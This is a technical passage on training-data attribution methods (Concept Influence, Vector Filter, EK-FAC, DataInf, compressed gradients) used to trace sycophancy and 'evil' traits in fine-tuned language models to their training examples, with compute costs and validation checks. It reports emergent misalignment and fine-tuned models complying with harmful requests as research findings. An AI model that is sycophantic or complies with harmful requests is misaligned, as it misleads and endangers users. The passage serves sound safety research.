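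Wording has less effect when f is a concept activation. The gradient of f with respect to the activations is then v for every query, so the query affects the score only through how the parameters produce its activations. If f is the log-probability of a reply, that gradient depends on every token in the reply. With the query about violent revenge, Concept Influence picked out groups of training examples about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality instead of tax relief. Its top group scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the ordinary influence function's top group, but the sizes are not comparable because one score estimates a change in activation and the other a change in loss.

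A higher activation along v does not guarantee a more sycophantic reply, because later layers may use the activation differently. Those later layers also have no effect on f, so the gradient of f with respect to their parameters is zero. If fine-tuning makes a model sycophantic by changing layers above the chosen one, a score computed with a layer-by-layer Hessian misses that change entirely. Kowal and colleagues took v from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B and layer 16 of Llama3.1-8B, and both models have layers above those.

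### Projection Difference and Vector Filter

Concept Influence needs a gradient for every training example. Through a series of simplifications, Kowal and colleagues derived two scores from it that take much less compute. For clarity, we treat each text as having a single activation vector.

The derivation begins by replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix, which leaves −∇fᵀ ∇L(z). Let J_q be the matrix of derivatives of the query's activations with respect to the parameters, let J_z be the same matrix for the training example, and let g be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the example's activations. By the chain rule, ∇f = J_qᵀ v. The parameters up to the chosen layer affect the loss only through the activations there, so their part of ∇L is J_zᵀ g, and the score becomes

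−vᵀ J_q J_zᵀ g.

The product J_q J_zᵀ describes how an update that alters the activations on the training example carries over to the query. Replacing this matrix with the identity as well gives

−v · g.

The formula no longer contains the query. It only compares v with −g, the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the training answer more likely.

The next step is an argument by analogy and not a derivation. Suppose the training example has prompt x and answer y, and the model's own answer to the same prompt is y′. Training moves the model from y′ toward y, so the difference between the activations on the two answers should point roughly the same way as −g. Substituting that difference gives

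Projection Difference = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)],

which is the score that Chen and colleagues had already proposed for screening training data. It requires the model to write an answer to every training prompt. Omitting that answer gives

Vector Filter = v · a(x, y),

which is simply the projection score of the training example. Researchers can also average projection scores over a whole stage of training.

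The two scores can rank the same examples differently. The table shows two invented examples, A and B, with projections onto a sycophancy direction.

| | Training answer | Model's own answer | Projection Difference | Vector Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 2 | −1 | 3 | 2 |

Answer A is more sycophantic, so Vector Filter ranks it first. But the model would have written something equally sycophantic without training on A, so it has little to learn from that answer. Projection Difference therefore ranks B first. Both scores need only the model from before fine-tuning, so a developer can use them to screen data in advance. Vector Filter ran about 20 times as fast as the gradient-based scores.

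After so many substitutions, the scores that need less compute may not agree with the original. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares twelve methods on seven fine-tuned models, though none of the methods uses a concept direction. Rankings agreed moderately between methods that used the same kind of information, but agreement was low across the different kinds, which were gradients, internal activations, text embeddings and shared words. Kowal and colleagues found something similar for their four methods. Vector Filter and Projection Difference, the two that need less compute, generally correlated more strongly with each other and with Concept Influence than with ordinary influence functions. Even ordinary influence functions and Concept Influence, which use the same Hessian, had correlations of only 0.37 to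 0.45 on three of the four datasets. Changing the measure can therefore change the ranking a great deal.

### The filtering experiments

Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on bad examples from a narrow field causes misbehaviour in unrelated conversations. They used four datasets:

- opinions on political questions, with fabricated statistics and conspiracy theories in the bad answers
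- medical advice, with dangerous recommendations such as skipping insulin doses
- computer code, with security flaws
- school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection, with faulty reasoning

Half of the examples in each dataset were bad and half were harmless. In one bad mathematics example, a girl sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the answer given is 96, from doubling 48. Such an example bears little resemblance to sycophancy, so this is a hard test of whether a measure can connect a trait to a different kind of data.

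They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on each mixture and ranked its examples by four methods: influence functions, Concept Influence, Projection Difference and Vector Filter. The queries for the two gradient-based methods were the fine-tuned model's replies that showed the trait most strongly, either the top one or the average over the top five. They then removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked examples, retrained, and had a language model score the result for sycophancy or "evil" from 0 to 100.

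For sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence and Projection Difference outperformed influence functions on all four datasets. Projection Difference was the best method for opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest this is because Qwen was already sycophantic before fine-tuning, scoring about 5%. Subtracting the model's own answer would then separate examples that increase sycophancy from those that only repeat what the model already does, as with answers A and B above.

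In Llama3.1-8B, influence functions again did worse than the methods that used a direction. Vector Filter worked well, especially for opinions and medical advice. Llama generally learned less misbehaviour than Qwen from some of the datasets, and it learned none from the insecure code, so the methods had no misbehaviour to trace in that case.

In the tests for "evil", Concept Influence was the best method for Qwen on every dataset, but the scores that need less compute were competitive when the training data resembled the test conversations. On the mathematics data, which did not resemble them, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples. A small fraction of the data could also have a disproportionate effect. Kowal and colleagues report that the full insecure-code dataset gave Qwen an "evil" score of about 1%, whereas a subset with the highest influence gave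 about 10%. Using five queries instead of one made little difference, so averaging over a handful of replies may not fix a measure that depends on wording.

Concept directions did better in these experiments, but the conditions suited them. Half of each dataset was deliberately bad, whereas the cause of sycophancy in ordinary post-training data may be far more diffuse. The persona vectors and the judge both followed Chen and colleagues' approach, so they probably reflected the same notion of sycophancy, which one to five sample replies could only partly convey.

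Kowal and colleagues also tried a real dataset, OpenAssistant Conversations, but only for "evil". Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of its English conversations raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. The gain is useful, but all three "evil" scores are close to the bottom of a 100-point scale, and the result may not carry over to sycophancy.

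### Warranted agreement and warmth

The quality of a ranking based on a direction depends on how well the direction represents sycophancy. A vector labelled "sycophancy" may instead encode general agreement or a friendly tone, neither of which is sycophantic in itself. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a definition under which politeness, warmth and genuine agreement count as sycophancy only if the model gives up its independent judgement to please the user.

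Buchan's experiment gives a reason to be careful about using agreement as the measure of sycophancy. He computed a direction from the difference between Llama-3-8B-Instruct's activations before agreeing replies and before disagreeing ones, then used it to make the model disagree more. Agreement fell by 89% on the topics where the model had endorsed both sides, but agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, also fell by 20%. The model represented the two kinds of agreement in largely separate regions of its activations, but the direction projected almost equally onto both.

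For attribution, that projection matters more than the difference in behaviour, because Vector Filter is itself a projection. With a direction like Buchan's, the correct reply "Yes, it's Canberra" could score as highly as "Yes, it's Sydney", and training data contain many replies that agree with a user who is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found, in three datasets of human preferences, that the preference for validating replies was often strongest where the user's claim deserved validation.

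A direction can distinguish sycophantic from genuine agreement if the contrast used to find it includes both and the researcher takes it from a suitable layer. Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) compared replies that agreed with false claims with a group that included replies agreeing with true ones. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity was about 0.07, though the directions partly converged again from layer 30. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the largest change in another behaviour averaged 1.0 point.

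A direction can steer a model successfully without meeting this standard. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that when labels mix several behaviours, a difference of averages overlaps with those behaviours, so a crude vector can reduce flattery and agreement together. Quite different vectors can also have similar effects. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), vectors for critical roles such as a sceptic or a judge achieved up to 68% of a purpose-built vector's reduction in sycophancy in a Gemma model and 98% in a Qwen model. Their cosine similarity to the purpose-built vector was low, so the two kinds of vector could rank the same training data very differently.

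Warmth is harder to separate from sycophancy, partly because people associate the two. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), ratings of a chatbot's sycophancy correlated with ratings of its empathy (r = 0.32) and agreeableness (r = 0.47). There is a similar overlap inside models. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. According to a summary in *The Geometry of Yes*, they linked the directions for "loving", "happy" and "calm" to sycophancy, and suppressing positive emotion made the model less sycophantic but harsher. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) found that more emotional intensity led models to match the user's opinion more often, and that this effect was steadier than the effect of how positive the emotion was.

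A persona vector could easily capture warmth as well as sycophancy, since a prompt that encourages sycophancy is likely to make replies warmer too. A researcher can check for this by comparing the projections of four groups of replies onto the vector: warm and neutral replies that agree with true claims, and warm and neutral replies that agree with false claims. If the vector isolates sycophantic agreement, the projection should depend much more on whether the claim is true than on the reply's tone.

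However, a high score for a warm and accurate training answer can be correct. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) trained models on answers rewritten to add empathy and reassurance, with instructions to preserve all the facts. The models became less reliable and more sycophantic. An answer that is not itself sycophantic can therefore help cause sycophancy, and a direction that ignored warmth completely might miss this effect.

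## Computing the scores, and what it costs

The damped score from the derivation,

−∇f(θˢ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ),

contains one quantity that is easy to compute, the gradient of the measure f, and two that are not. The matrix G has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 8 billion parameters it has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. At two bytes each, they would fill 128 million one-terabyte drives. The number of operations needed to invert a matrix grows roughly with the cube of its number of rows. Here that is 5 × 10²⁹ operations, or 16 million years on a GPU that performs 10¹⁵ per second.

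The score uses only the product of the inverse with ∇f, so a researcher doesn't need to compute the whole inverse. They can compute that product once per query and then take its dot product with the gradient of each training example. The second difficulty is the size of those training gradients. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) puts a single gradient for an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 GB, so the gradients for 2.2 million fine-tuning examples would occupy 35 petabytes. Every method therefore has to approximate G, and either recompute the training gradients for each new set of queries or store them in compressed form.

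### EK-FAC

EK-FAC, the method that Grosse and colleagues used, first ignores all interactions between layers, which leaves one block of G per layer. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its block still has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries.

The next step uses the structure of a linear layer. For one token, the gradient of the layer's weights is the product of two vectors: a, the activations that enter the layer, and δ, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The block is then the average over tokens of aaᵀ ⊗ δδᵀ, where ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. The approximation replaces the average of the products with the product of the averages:

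average of (aaᵀ ⊗ δδᵀ) ≈ A ⊗ B, where A is the average of aaᵀ and B is the average of δδᵀ.

A and B have 16.8 million entries each, which a GPU can handle easily. Their eigenvectors, the directions that a matrix stretches without turning, combine to give the eigenvectors of A ⊗ B, so there is no need to write out the large matrix.

The method described so far is an older one, K-FAC. It estimates the curvature along each combined direction as an eigenvalue of A times an eigenvalue of B, which is wrong if large activations tend to coincide with large gradients. For example, a layer might have a single weight and process two equally common kinds of token, one with a = δ = 1 and the other with a = δ = 3. The true average of a²δ² is 41, but the average of a² times the average of δ² is 5 × 5 = 25. Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC, or EK-FAC, corrects this error. It keeps K-FAC's directions, runs examples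 through the model again, and measures the mean squared gradient along each direction. To apply the damped inverse to ∇f, a program expresses ∇f in these directions, divides each component by its measured curvature plus λ, and converts the result back.

EK-FAC leaves out the curvature between layers and any curvature within a layer that its fixed directions don't capture. Kreer and colleagues point out that fitting on more data does not remove these structural errors. The method also covers only certain types of layer. Heo and colleagues left out the embeddings, the normalization parameters and the output layer, so their scores don't reflect how a training example changes those parts of the model.

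Researchers often simplify further. Kowal and colleagues fitted the factors on 5,000 examples and used only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. They also tested using only every fifth or sixth layer. The resulting scores usually had a correlation above 0.9 with scores from all the layers, but only 0.6 to 0.7 for the medical and mathematics data.

### DataInf

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a model's original weights fixed during fine-tuning and trains only a pair of thin matrices added to each weight matrix. Min and colleagues used it to train a reward model from Llama-3-8B, with 42 million adjustable parameters instead of 8 billion. A gradient then takes up 160 MB, but G still has 1.8 × 10¹⁵ entries.

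DataInf avoids G with a closed formula. Write uⱼ for the gradient of training example j, and approximate G by the average of uⱼuⱼᵀ over the n examples. For a single example, the damped inverse is exactly

(uuᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ) (I − uuᵀ / (λ + uᵀu)).

DataInf averages these single-example inverses, although the correct order would be to average first and then invert:

(G + λI)⁻¹ ≈ (1/(nλ)) Σ (I − uⱼuⱼᵀ / (λ + uⱼᵀuⱼ)).

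With this substitution, the score contains nothing but dot products between gradients.

The one-parameter model illustrates DataInf's error. Its ten gradients are −0.4 six times and 0.6 four times, so their mean square is 0.24, the same as the Hessian. With λ = 0.01, the exact inverse is 4.0 and DataInf gives 4.6. The error can be much larger with many parameters, because a single example constrains the model in only one direction. Min and colleagues cite a worst-case bound that grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer, though the real error may be far smaller. DataInf therefore suits adapters better than full models. It has little use for pretraining data, because pretraining changes all the weights and happens before any adapter exists.

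### Compressed gradients

Storing 100,000 of these adapter gradients would take 15.6 TB, so DataInf normally computes each gradient at least twice instead of keeping it. Min and colleagues avoid recomputing gradients by using OPORP, short for "one permutation, one random projection". It randomly shuffles the 42 million entries of a gradient, multiplies each by +1 or −1 at random, splits the list into 65,536 bins of about 640 entries, and sums the entries in each bin. It uses the same shuffle and signs for every gradient.

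This works because the errors cancel on average. Suppose two gradients are (1, 2) and (3, 1), with a dot product of 5, and both entries of each fall into one bin. If the two entries get the same sign, the bins hold 3 and 4, up to a shared sign, and their product is 12. If the entries get opposite signs, the bins hold −1 and 2, again up to a shared sign, and their product is −2. The average of 12 and −2 is 5. With 65,536 bins, much of this noise averages out within a single compression. Each gradient shrinks to 256 KB and the whole store to 24.4 GB. In the sycophancy experiment, the scores had a correlation of 0.93 with those from uncompressed DataInf.

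Random projection follows the same idea but also makes the Hessian small. TRAK multiplies each full gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of coordinates, then builds and inverts G in that smaller space. In large models, the size of the random matrix becomes a problem. Reducing one 4,096 × 4,096 layer to 1,024 coordinates would take a matrix with 17 billion entries. LoGra instead reduces the layer's inputs and outputs separately, from 4,096 to 32 each, which takes two matrices with about 262,000 entries in total and leaves 32 × 32 = 1,024 coordinates.

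Projection discards the information outside the coordinates it keeps. Li and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy by retraining GPT2-small on 100 random halves of its training data and correlating the actual results with each method's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.39 for EK-FAC. For LoGra it was 0.31 with 575 GiB of stored gradients, but only 0.14 with 36 GiB. Dot products between projected gradients, which don't use the Hessian, reached only 0.06 even with 575 GiB, so leaving out the Hessian reduced accuracy more than compressing the gradients to 36 GiB did.

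Several methods from 2026 are designed to keep more information in less space. LoRIF, Li and colleagues' method, approximates each 32 × 32 block of coordinates as the product of two 32-entry vectors, so it stores 64 numbers instead of 1,024. For Olmo 3 7B, this reduced storage from 1,639 GiB to 81 GiB with a small loss of quality. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses a simplified version of LoRIF to trace losses of safety to training data.

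Heo and colleagues' method, EOGP, chooses its coordinates with EK-FAC and principal component analysis rather than at random, then keeps only the sign of each coordinate and one overall scale per layer. This reduces a gradient of a 32-billion-parameter model from 62.4 GB to 116 KB. On GPT-2, EOGP predicted the results of retraining better than the other compression methods they tested, even when those had 16 times as much storage. *Influcoder* (2026) trains a small text encoder to reproduce influence rankings, which makes it 18 times as fast as the quickest comparable substitute. Its rankings contain both the encoder's errors and those of the influence scores it learned from.

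### Bayesian influence functions

Kreer and colleagues use neither a Hessian nor a gradient for each example. They sample many slightly different sets of parameters near the trained ones and define the score as

−Cov(L(z, θ), f(θ)),

where the covariance is taken over the samples. Suppose f is the log-probability of a sycophantic reply. If that reply tends to be likelier in the samples that have a lower loss on example z, the covariance is negative and the score is positive.

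The method produces samples by starting at the trained parameters and taking small training steps with random noise added, while a penalty pulls the parameters back toward their starting values. At each sample, or draw, it runs all the training examples and queries through the model and records their losses. It works for any differentiable architecture and can score individual tokens with little extra computation.

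The drawbacks are sampling error and some arbitrary settings. The score's definition includes the strength of the pull and the amount of noise, and Kreer and colleagues say that how to choose them is not yet rigorously understood. In small image classifiers, their scores predicted the results of retraining about as well as EK-FAC's did, but EK-FAC was around five times as fast. With 400 training sequences and 18 queries, sampling became the faster method as models grew, and it was about 100 times as fast as EK-FAC for the largest Pythia language models.

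That advantage depends on the small number of sequences, because every draw requires another pass over all of them. In slides for a 2026 conference, Kreer and colleagues list about 50 million tokens and models of about 3 billion parameters among the method's limits.

### Running times and a scaling estimate

The table shows published running times, converted to GPU-seconds per example and then scaled to 2.2 million examples, the size of the SFT dataset for Olmo 3 7B that Li and colleagues used. They timed LoGra and LoRIF. Kowal and colleagues timed Vector Filter, Projection Difference and the smaller EK-FAC job, Min and colleagues timed both versions of DataInf, and Heo and colleagues timed EOGP. The larger EK-FAC job comes from a data-filtering experiment on Olmo 3 7B.

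| Method | Measured job | GPU-seconds per example | Stored per example | GPU-hours for 2.2 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector Filter | 1,000 examples in 57 s | 0.06 | One score | 35 |
| EOGP | 7B model on one B200 | 0.10 | 58 KB | 61 |
| LoGra | 2.2 million examples in 68 h on one H200 | 0.11 | 800 KB | 68 |
| LoRIF | 2.2 million examples in 68 h on one H200 | 0.11 | 39 KB | 68 |
| Projection Difference | 1,000 examples in 142 s | 0.14 | One score | 87 |
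| DataInf with OPORP | 100,000 preference pairs in 11.1 h plus 92 s | 0.40 | 256 KB | 245 |
| DataInf | 100,000 preference pairs in 28.8 h | 1.04 | One score | 630 |
| EK-FAC, without the fit | 1,000 examples in 1,161 s | 1.16 | One score | 710 |
| EK-FAC, with the fit | About 25,000 examples in 2 h on eight H200s | 2.3 | One score | 1,400 |

The last column assumes that time grows in proportion to the number of examples, that their average length stays the same, and that a job ran on one GPU unless the table gives another number. The figure in the final row is somewhat too high, because fitting does not have to take longer on a larger dataset. The GPUs and text lengths also differ between rows, so small differences in the estimates mean little.

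At the $2 per GPU-hour used earlier for Olmo 3, the estimates range from about $70 to $2,800. Larger models are affordable too. Li and colleagues built a LoRIF store for Apertus-70B from 3.8 million examples in 186 hours on two H200s, which would cost about $740 at the same rate.

A different implementation could change these figures by a factor of ten. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), an EK-FAC job that produced scores for three methods took 39 hours on an A100 for 5,000 documents, or 28 seconds each, although each gradient had only 130 million entries. At that rate, 2.2 million documents would take about 17,000 GPU-hours.

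Bayesian influence functions would also take a lot of compute at this size. If running text through a model without computing gradients takes a third as long as the LoGra job, each draw would need about 23 GPU-hours, and 2,000 draws would need 45,000.

For pretraining, tokens are a better unit than examples. Li and colleagues cut each SFT example off at 1,024 tokens, so their 68-hour job covered at most 2.25 billion tokens. Olmo 3's pretraining used 5.9 trillion tokens, at least 2,600 times as many. At the same speed, building a LoGra or LoRIF store would take at least 178,000 GPU-hours, which is about $360,000, or a week on 1,024 GPUs. If the text were split into 1,024-token pieces, the store would occupy 4.6 petabytes with LoGra and about 230 terabytes with LoRIF.

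These figures are plausible because pretraining consists mainly of computing gradients for the same text. Any method that needs a gradient for every document therefore takes roughly as much compute as pretraining the model again. Vector Filter needs no gradients and might take 60,000 GPU-hours. Because scoring every document takes this much compute, studies of pretraining data usually shortlist documents first.

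### One-off costs and costs per query

Fitting EK-FAC or building a store of compressed gradients happens once for a given model and dataset, but scoring must be repeated for each new set of queries. Li and colleagues timed both steps on GPT2-small with 233,000 training sequences. EK-FAC took 7 hours to fit and another 20 hours to score a batch of 487 queries, because scoring recomputed the training gradients. LoGra took 37 minutes to build its largest store and then 211 seconds per batch. In a similar test, loading the stored gradients took 96% of LoGra's query time. For Olmo 3 7B, after 68 hours of preparation, 1,000 queries took 13 minutes with LoGra and 36 seconds with LoRIF.

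A study of sycophancy may need fewer queries than these batches contain. A measure averaged over 300 replies has a single gradient, so it counts as one query. Someone who wants separate rankings for flattery and sycophantic agreement can keep both query gradients in memory, go through the training data once and store only the scores. Grosse and colleagues extended this approach by compressing the query gradients instead of the training gradients, so more query gradients fit in memory for each pass.

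Stored gradients are more useful if the measure is likely to change, for example while a researcher tries different replies, adds a neutral prompt or moves a concept direction to another layer. With Min and colleagues' store, each new validation set would take about 92 seconds instead of another 28.8 hours. But a store is valid only for the checkpoint that produced it, so comparing the sources of sycophancy before and after DPO would require two stores.

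### The cost of retraining

Checking a ranking by retraining often takes more compute than producing it. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which traced grammatical knowledge to training sentences, trained 275 models, mainly to test whether the highest-ranked sentences mattered. This took about 5,700 hours on H100 GPUs. Fitting EK-FAC and computing the scores took 190 hours on less powerful L40S GPUs.

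The proportions are likely to be similar in other setups. Training for one pass over the data takes about as much compute as building a gradient store, because both compute a gradient for every example. A retraining test needs many such passes. To compare four rankings at two removal thresholds with three random seeds each, a researcher must train 24 models, plus six with random examples removed as a control. At 68 GPU-hours per model, the 30 models would take about 2,000 GPU-hours, or 30 times as many as building the LoGra store.

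The experiment behind the larger EK-FAC job trained only adapters on a 1% sample of the data to reduce costs, but retraining still took most of the time and money. Heo and colleagues considered retraining prohibitive for models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, so they instead checked whether their compressed scores ranked the examples as EK-FAC did. This check tests the compression but not EK-FAC itself.

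## Checking whether a ranking of training examples is real

Every attribution method produces a ranking, even when its scores are mostly noise. Researchers check rankings in four main ways. They read the top examples, test whether the method recovers a cause they planted, compare its predictions with the behavior of models retrained on many subsets of the data, or change the top examples and retrain. Reading takes almost no compute, a planted cause takes at least one extra training run, and the other two checks take tens to thousands of runs.

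### Reading the highest-ranked examples

Reading the top-ranked examples can expose an obvious failure. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on a mixture of harmful and harmless answers. The model complied when they asked it how to commit insider trading. DataInf ranked an answer about recycling paper as the most influential training example for that response, although the data also contained instructions for stealing someone's identity.

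A list that looks plausible is weaker evidence, because readers judge examples by resemblance, which was a poor guide to influence in the LoRIF experiment. An example can also be indirectly relevant. In *Under the Influence*, most top-ranked sentences that lacked the full grammatical pattern still contained part of it. For instance, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

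A reader who expects to find deference in a list of training texts will probably find some. Mixing the top examples with random ones and hiding the ranks removes that bias, but the reader is still judging relevance.

### Recovering a planted cause

To plant a cause, a researcher might mix 500 answers that give in to a mistaken user with 9,500 ordinary ones, fine-tune a model on all 10,000, and rank them by influence. The precision is the share of the top 500 that are planted answers. A random ranking would have a precision of about 5%, so 20% would be four times chance.

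The planted examples also need to have caused the behaviour. If a model trained without them is just as sycophantic, a method that ranks them low has made no mistake. *Under the Influence* checked this by training a second model without the relevant sentences. For three of the four grammatical patterns, accuracy fell to about chance in the models trained on the most text. Facts were harder to remove. The model trained on Wikipedia got 20.5% of the facts supported by its training text right, and filtering out the sentences about those facts lowered this figure by only 3.2 percentage points. The researchers therefore tested attribution only on facts that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong.

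Even on these cases, success depended on the target. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the same grammatical pattern. For facts, at most 35% mentioned both things the fact connects. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns. TrackStar, which builds a substitute for the Hessian from compressed gradients, did best on facts, and plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. Each result comes from a single random seed.

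A method that can't find a small set of planted examples known to cause sycophancy is unlikely to find a subtler cause. Success is weaker evidence than failure, because planted examples are often conspicuous enough for a keyword search to find, and natural sycophancy may come from many examples that each contribute a little.

### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well influence scores predict the results of retraining on random parts of the data. The definition below follows Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. Draw M random subsets S₁, …, S_M of the training data, each containing the same fraction of it, such as half. For each subset S, compute

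G(S) = the sum of the influence scores of the examples in S,

F(S) = the average of the measure f over models trained on S with different random seeds.

The LDS is the rank correlation between G and F across the M subsets, averaged over queries. It is 1 if the scores put the subsets in the right order and about 0 if they are uninformative. The 0.39 given earlier for EK-FAC on GPT2-small is an LDS.

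In practice, researchers estimate F from a few runs per subset, and the remaining noise lowers the score. Let λ be the variance in f between runs on the same subset, divided by the variance in F between subsets. With R runs per subset, an ordinary (Pearson) correlation comes out as

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R).

Vary and colleagues estimated a median λ of 3.43 for an image classifier and 0.39 for GPT-2. With five runs per subset, the measured correlation would therefore be 77% of the true one for the classifier and 96% for GPT-2. They also showed how to estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it. Their method estimated the usual five-run score just as accurately with between a fifth and a half as many retrainings.

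Noise could be a much larger problem for sycophancy. Suppose 10,000 examples in a dataset of a million promote it. A random half of the dataset contains 5,000 of them, give or take about 50, so the subsets differ by only around 1% in how many they contain. Differences between random seeds could easily hide the effect of such a small change, and an accurate method would then get a low score.

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that the LDS also tests only sums of individual scores. If either of two groups of answers is enough to teach a model to give in, removing one group changes nothing but removing both changes a great deal, which no sum of fixed scores can represent.

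A high LDS does not show that F is a good measure of sycophancy, because the scores could accurately predict the log-probability of "You're right, it's Sydney" without predicting how often the model gives in to users. A researcher can test the scores and the measure together by having a judge rate the retrained models' replies and using the rate of sycophancy as F.

According to *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, these checks typically require retraining the model hundreds or thousands of times. Researchers therefore usually run them on small models, and a good result there may not hold for a larger one.

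### The retraining test

In a retraining test, the researcher removes or rewrites the highest-ranked examples, trains the model again, and compares the result with that of making the same change to random examples. This is the most direct check, because it measures what a developer would gain by acting on the ranking. It takes fewer runs than an LDS, but each run has to train the model being studied. Kowal and colleagues' filtering experiments mostly worked this way.

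*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) describes a variant called the brittleness test, in which the researcher counts how many of the top examples must be removed before a prediction flips. A better ranking requires fewer removals. In the Canberra conversation, the researcher would count how many must be removed before the model sticks to its answer.

If removing the top-ranked 5% of examples reduces sycophancy more than removing a random 5%, the top examples mattered as a group. The result doesn't show that each of them mattered or that they were the main source. If nothing changes, the ranking may be wrong, or the remaining data may teach the same habit. Adding extra copies of the top examples can help distinguish these cases. The random examples should match the top ones in length and source. Otherwise the two removals could take out different amounts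 of training data, and the comparison would partly measure that difference.

The number of runs matters because the sycophancy rate can vary between seeds. If its standard deviation is 3 percentage points, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of 3 × √(2/3), or about 2.4 points. A reduction of 2 points is smaller than that, so it would be very weak evidence of a real effect.

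### Early evidence of fragility

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence scores with retraining in several image classifiers. For a hard test image of a handwritten digit, they retrained without each of the 40 highest-scoring training images in turn. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.87 in a network with 2,600 parameters but 0.22 in the much deeper ResNet-50. Training the small network without weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, lowered the correlation to 0.35. In a similar experiment with the small network, correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image.

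On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15. But the retraining results were unreliable. Two more passes over the full dataset changed the loss on one test image by 0.679, which could easily exceed the effect of deleting a single image. Basu and colleagues suggested testing groups of examples instead.

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined these experiments and the procedures for validating influence functions in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023). Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues report in *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) that Epifano's team attributed part of the fragility to the design of the evaluation. This fits Bae and colleagues' finding that influence scores estimate something other than the effect of retraining from scratch.

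Li, Zhao and colleagues studied the same question in language models, using adapters fine-tuned on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. In one task, they mixed 20 harmful examples with different numbers of harmless ones and checked whether the example ranked highest for a harmful reply was itself harmful. The table gives the results for Llama 2. Its last column shows a method that compares final-layer activations and uses no gradients.

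| Harmful and harmless examples | Chance | DataInf | Activation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 50% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| 20 and 60 | 25% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| 20 and 230 | 8% | 7.3% | 97.7% |

The harmful examples caused the model to comply with harmful requests. A model fine-tuned only on harmless data complied with 0.48% of these requests, compared with 90.48% for one fine-tuned on the mixture. But the test favours methods that rank examples by similarity, because it counts any harmful example as a correct answer, regardless of its effect. This bias can't fully explain activation similarity's performance, because when the researchers fine-tuned models on the examples each method had selected, those selected by activation similarity gave better results on two of three other tasks. On the third, all the methods did about equally well.

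Li, Zhao and colleagues proposed three reasons for the failure. Damping left the Hessian with almost no effect on the scores. The scores also changed erratically between checkpoints. Harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the parameters equally far from where they started, although only the harmful fine-tuning made the model unsafe. This last argument is the weakest, because an influence score also depends, through the gradient of f, on the direction in which the parameters move.

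Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024) got better results in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*. They traced false information in a model's output to fine-tuning examples that contained such information. They too compared gradients without a Hessian, but they averaged the scores over several checkpoints and subtracted the scores computed on the model before fine-tuning. The area under the curve (AUC), here the probability that a responsible example ranks above one that isn't responsible, averaged 91.6%. So the failures that Li, Zhao and colleagues found don't apply to every gradient-based score. The subtraction is much like the one in Projection Difference, which also discounts what the model already did.

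### Better Hessians

If approximation errors contribute to these failures, a more accurate Hessian should help. Hong and colleagues tested this on 1,617 images of digits, using networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. For each setting, they trained 5,000 networks, with 50 seeds on each of 100 random halves of the data.

More accurate matrices generally gave a higher LDS. The exact Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix did best, followed by the Gauss-Newton matrix without interactions between layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. The LDS fell for every method as networks became deeper. In the eight-layer network, the differences between methods shrank with longer training. Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix caused 72% of the drop in LDS from the exact Hessian to K-FAC after ten passes over the data, but 5% after 1,000 passes. Language models, like the briefly trained network,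 stop short of a minimum, so the choice of matrix may matter for them too, but networks this small are weak evidence.

EK-FAC was consistently better than K-FAC in the digit networks. In language models, however, *Under the Influence* found that EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction did not clearly improve attribution, and left it out of the main experiments.

### Where the choice of method changes the answer

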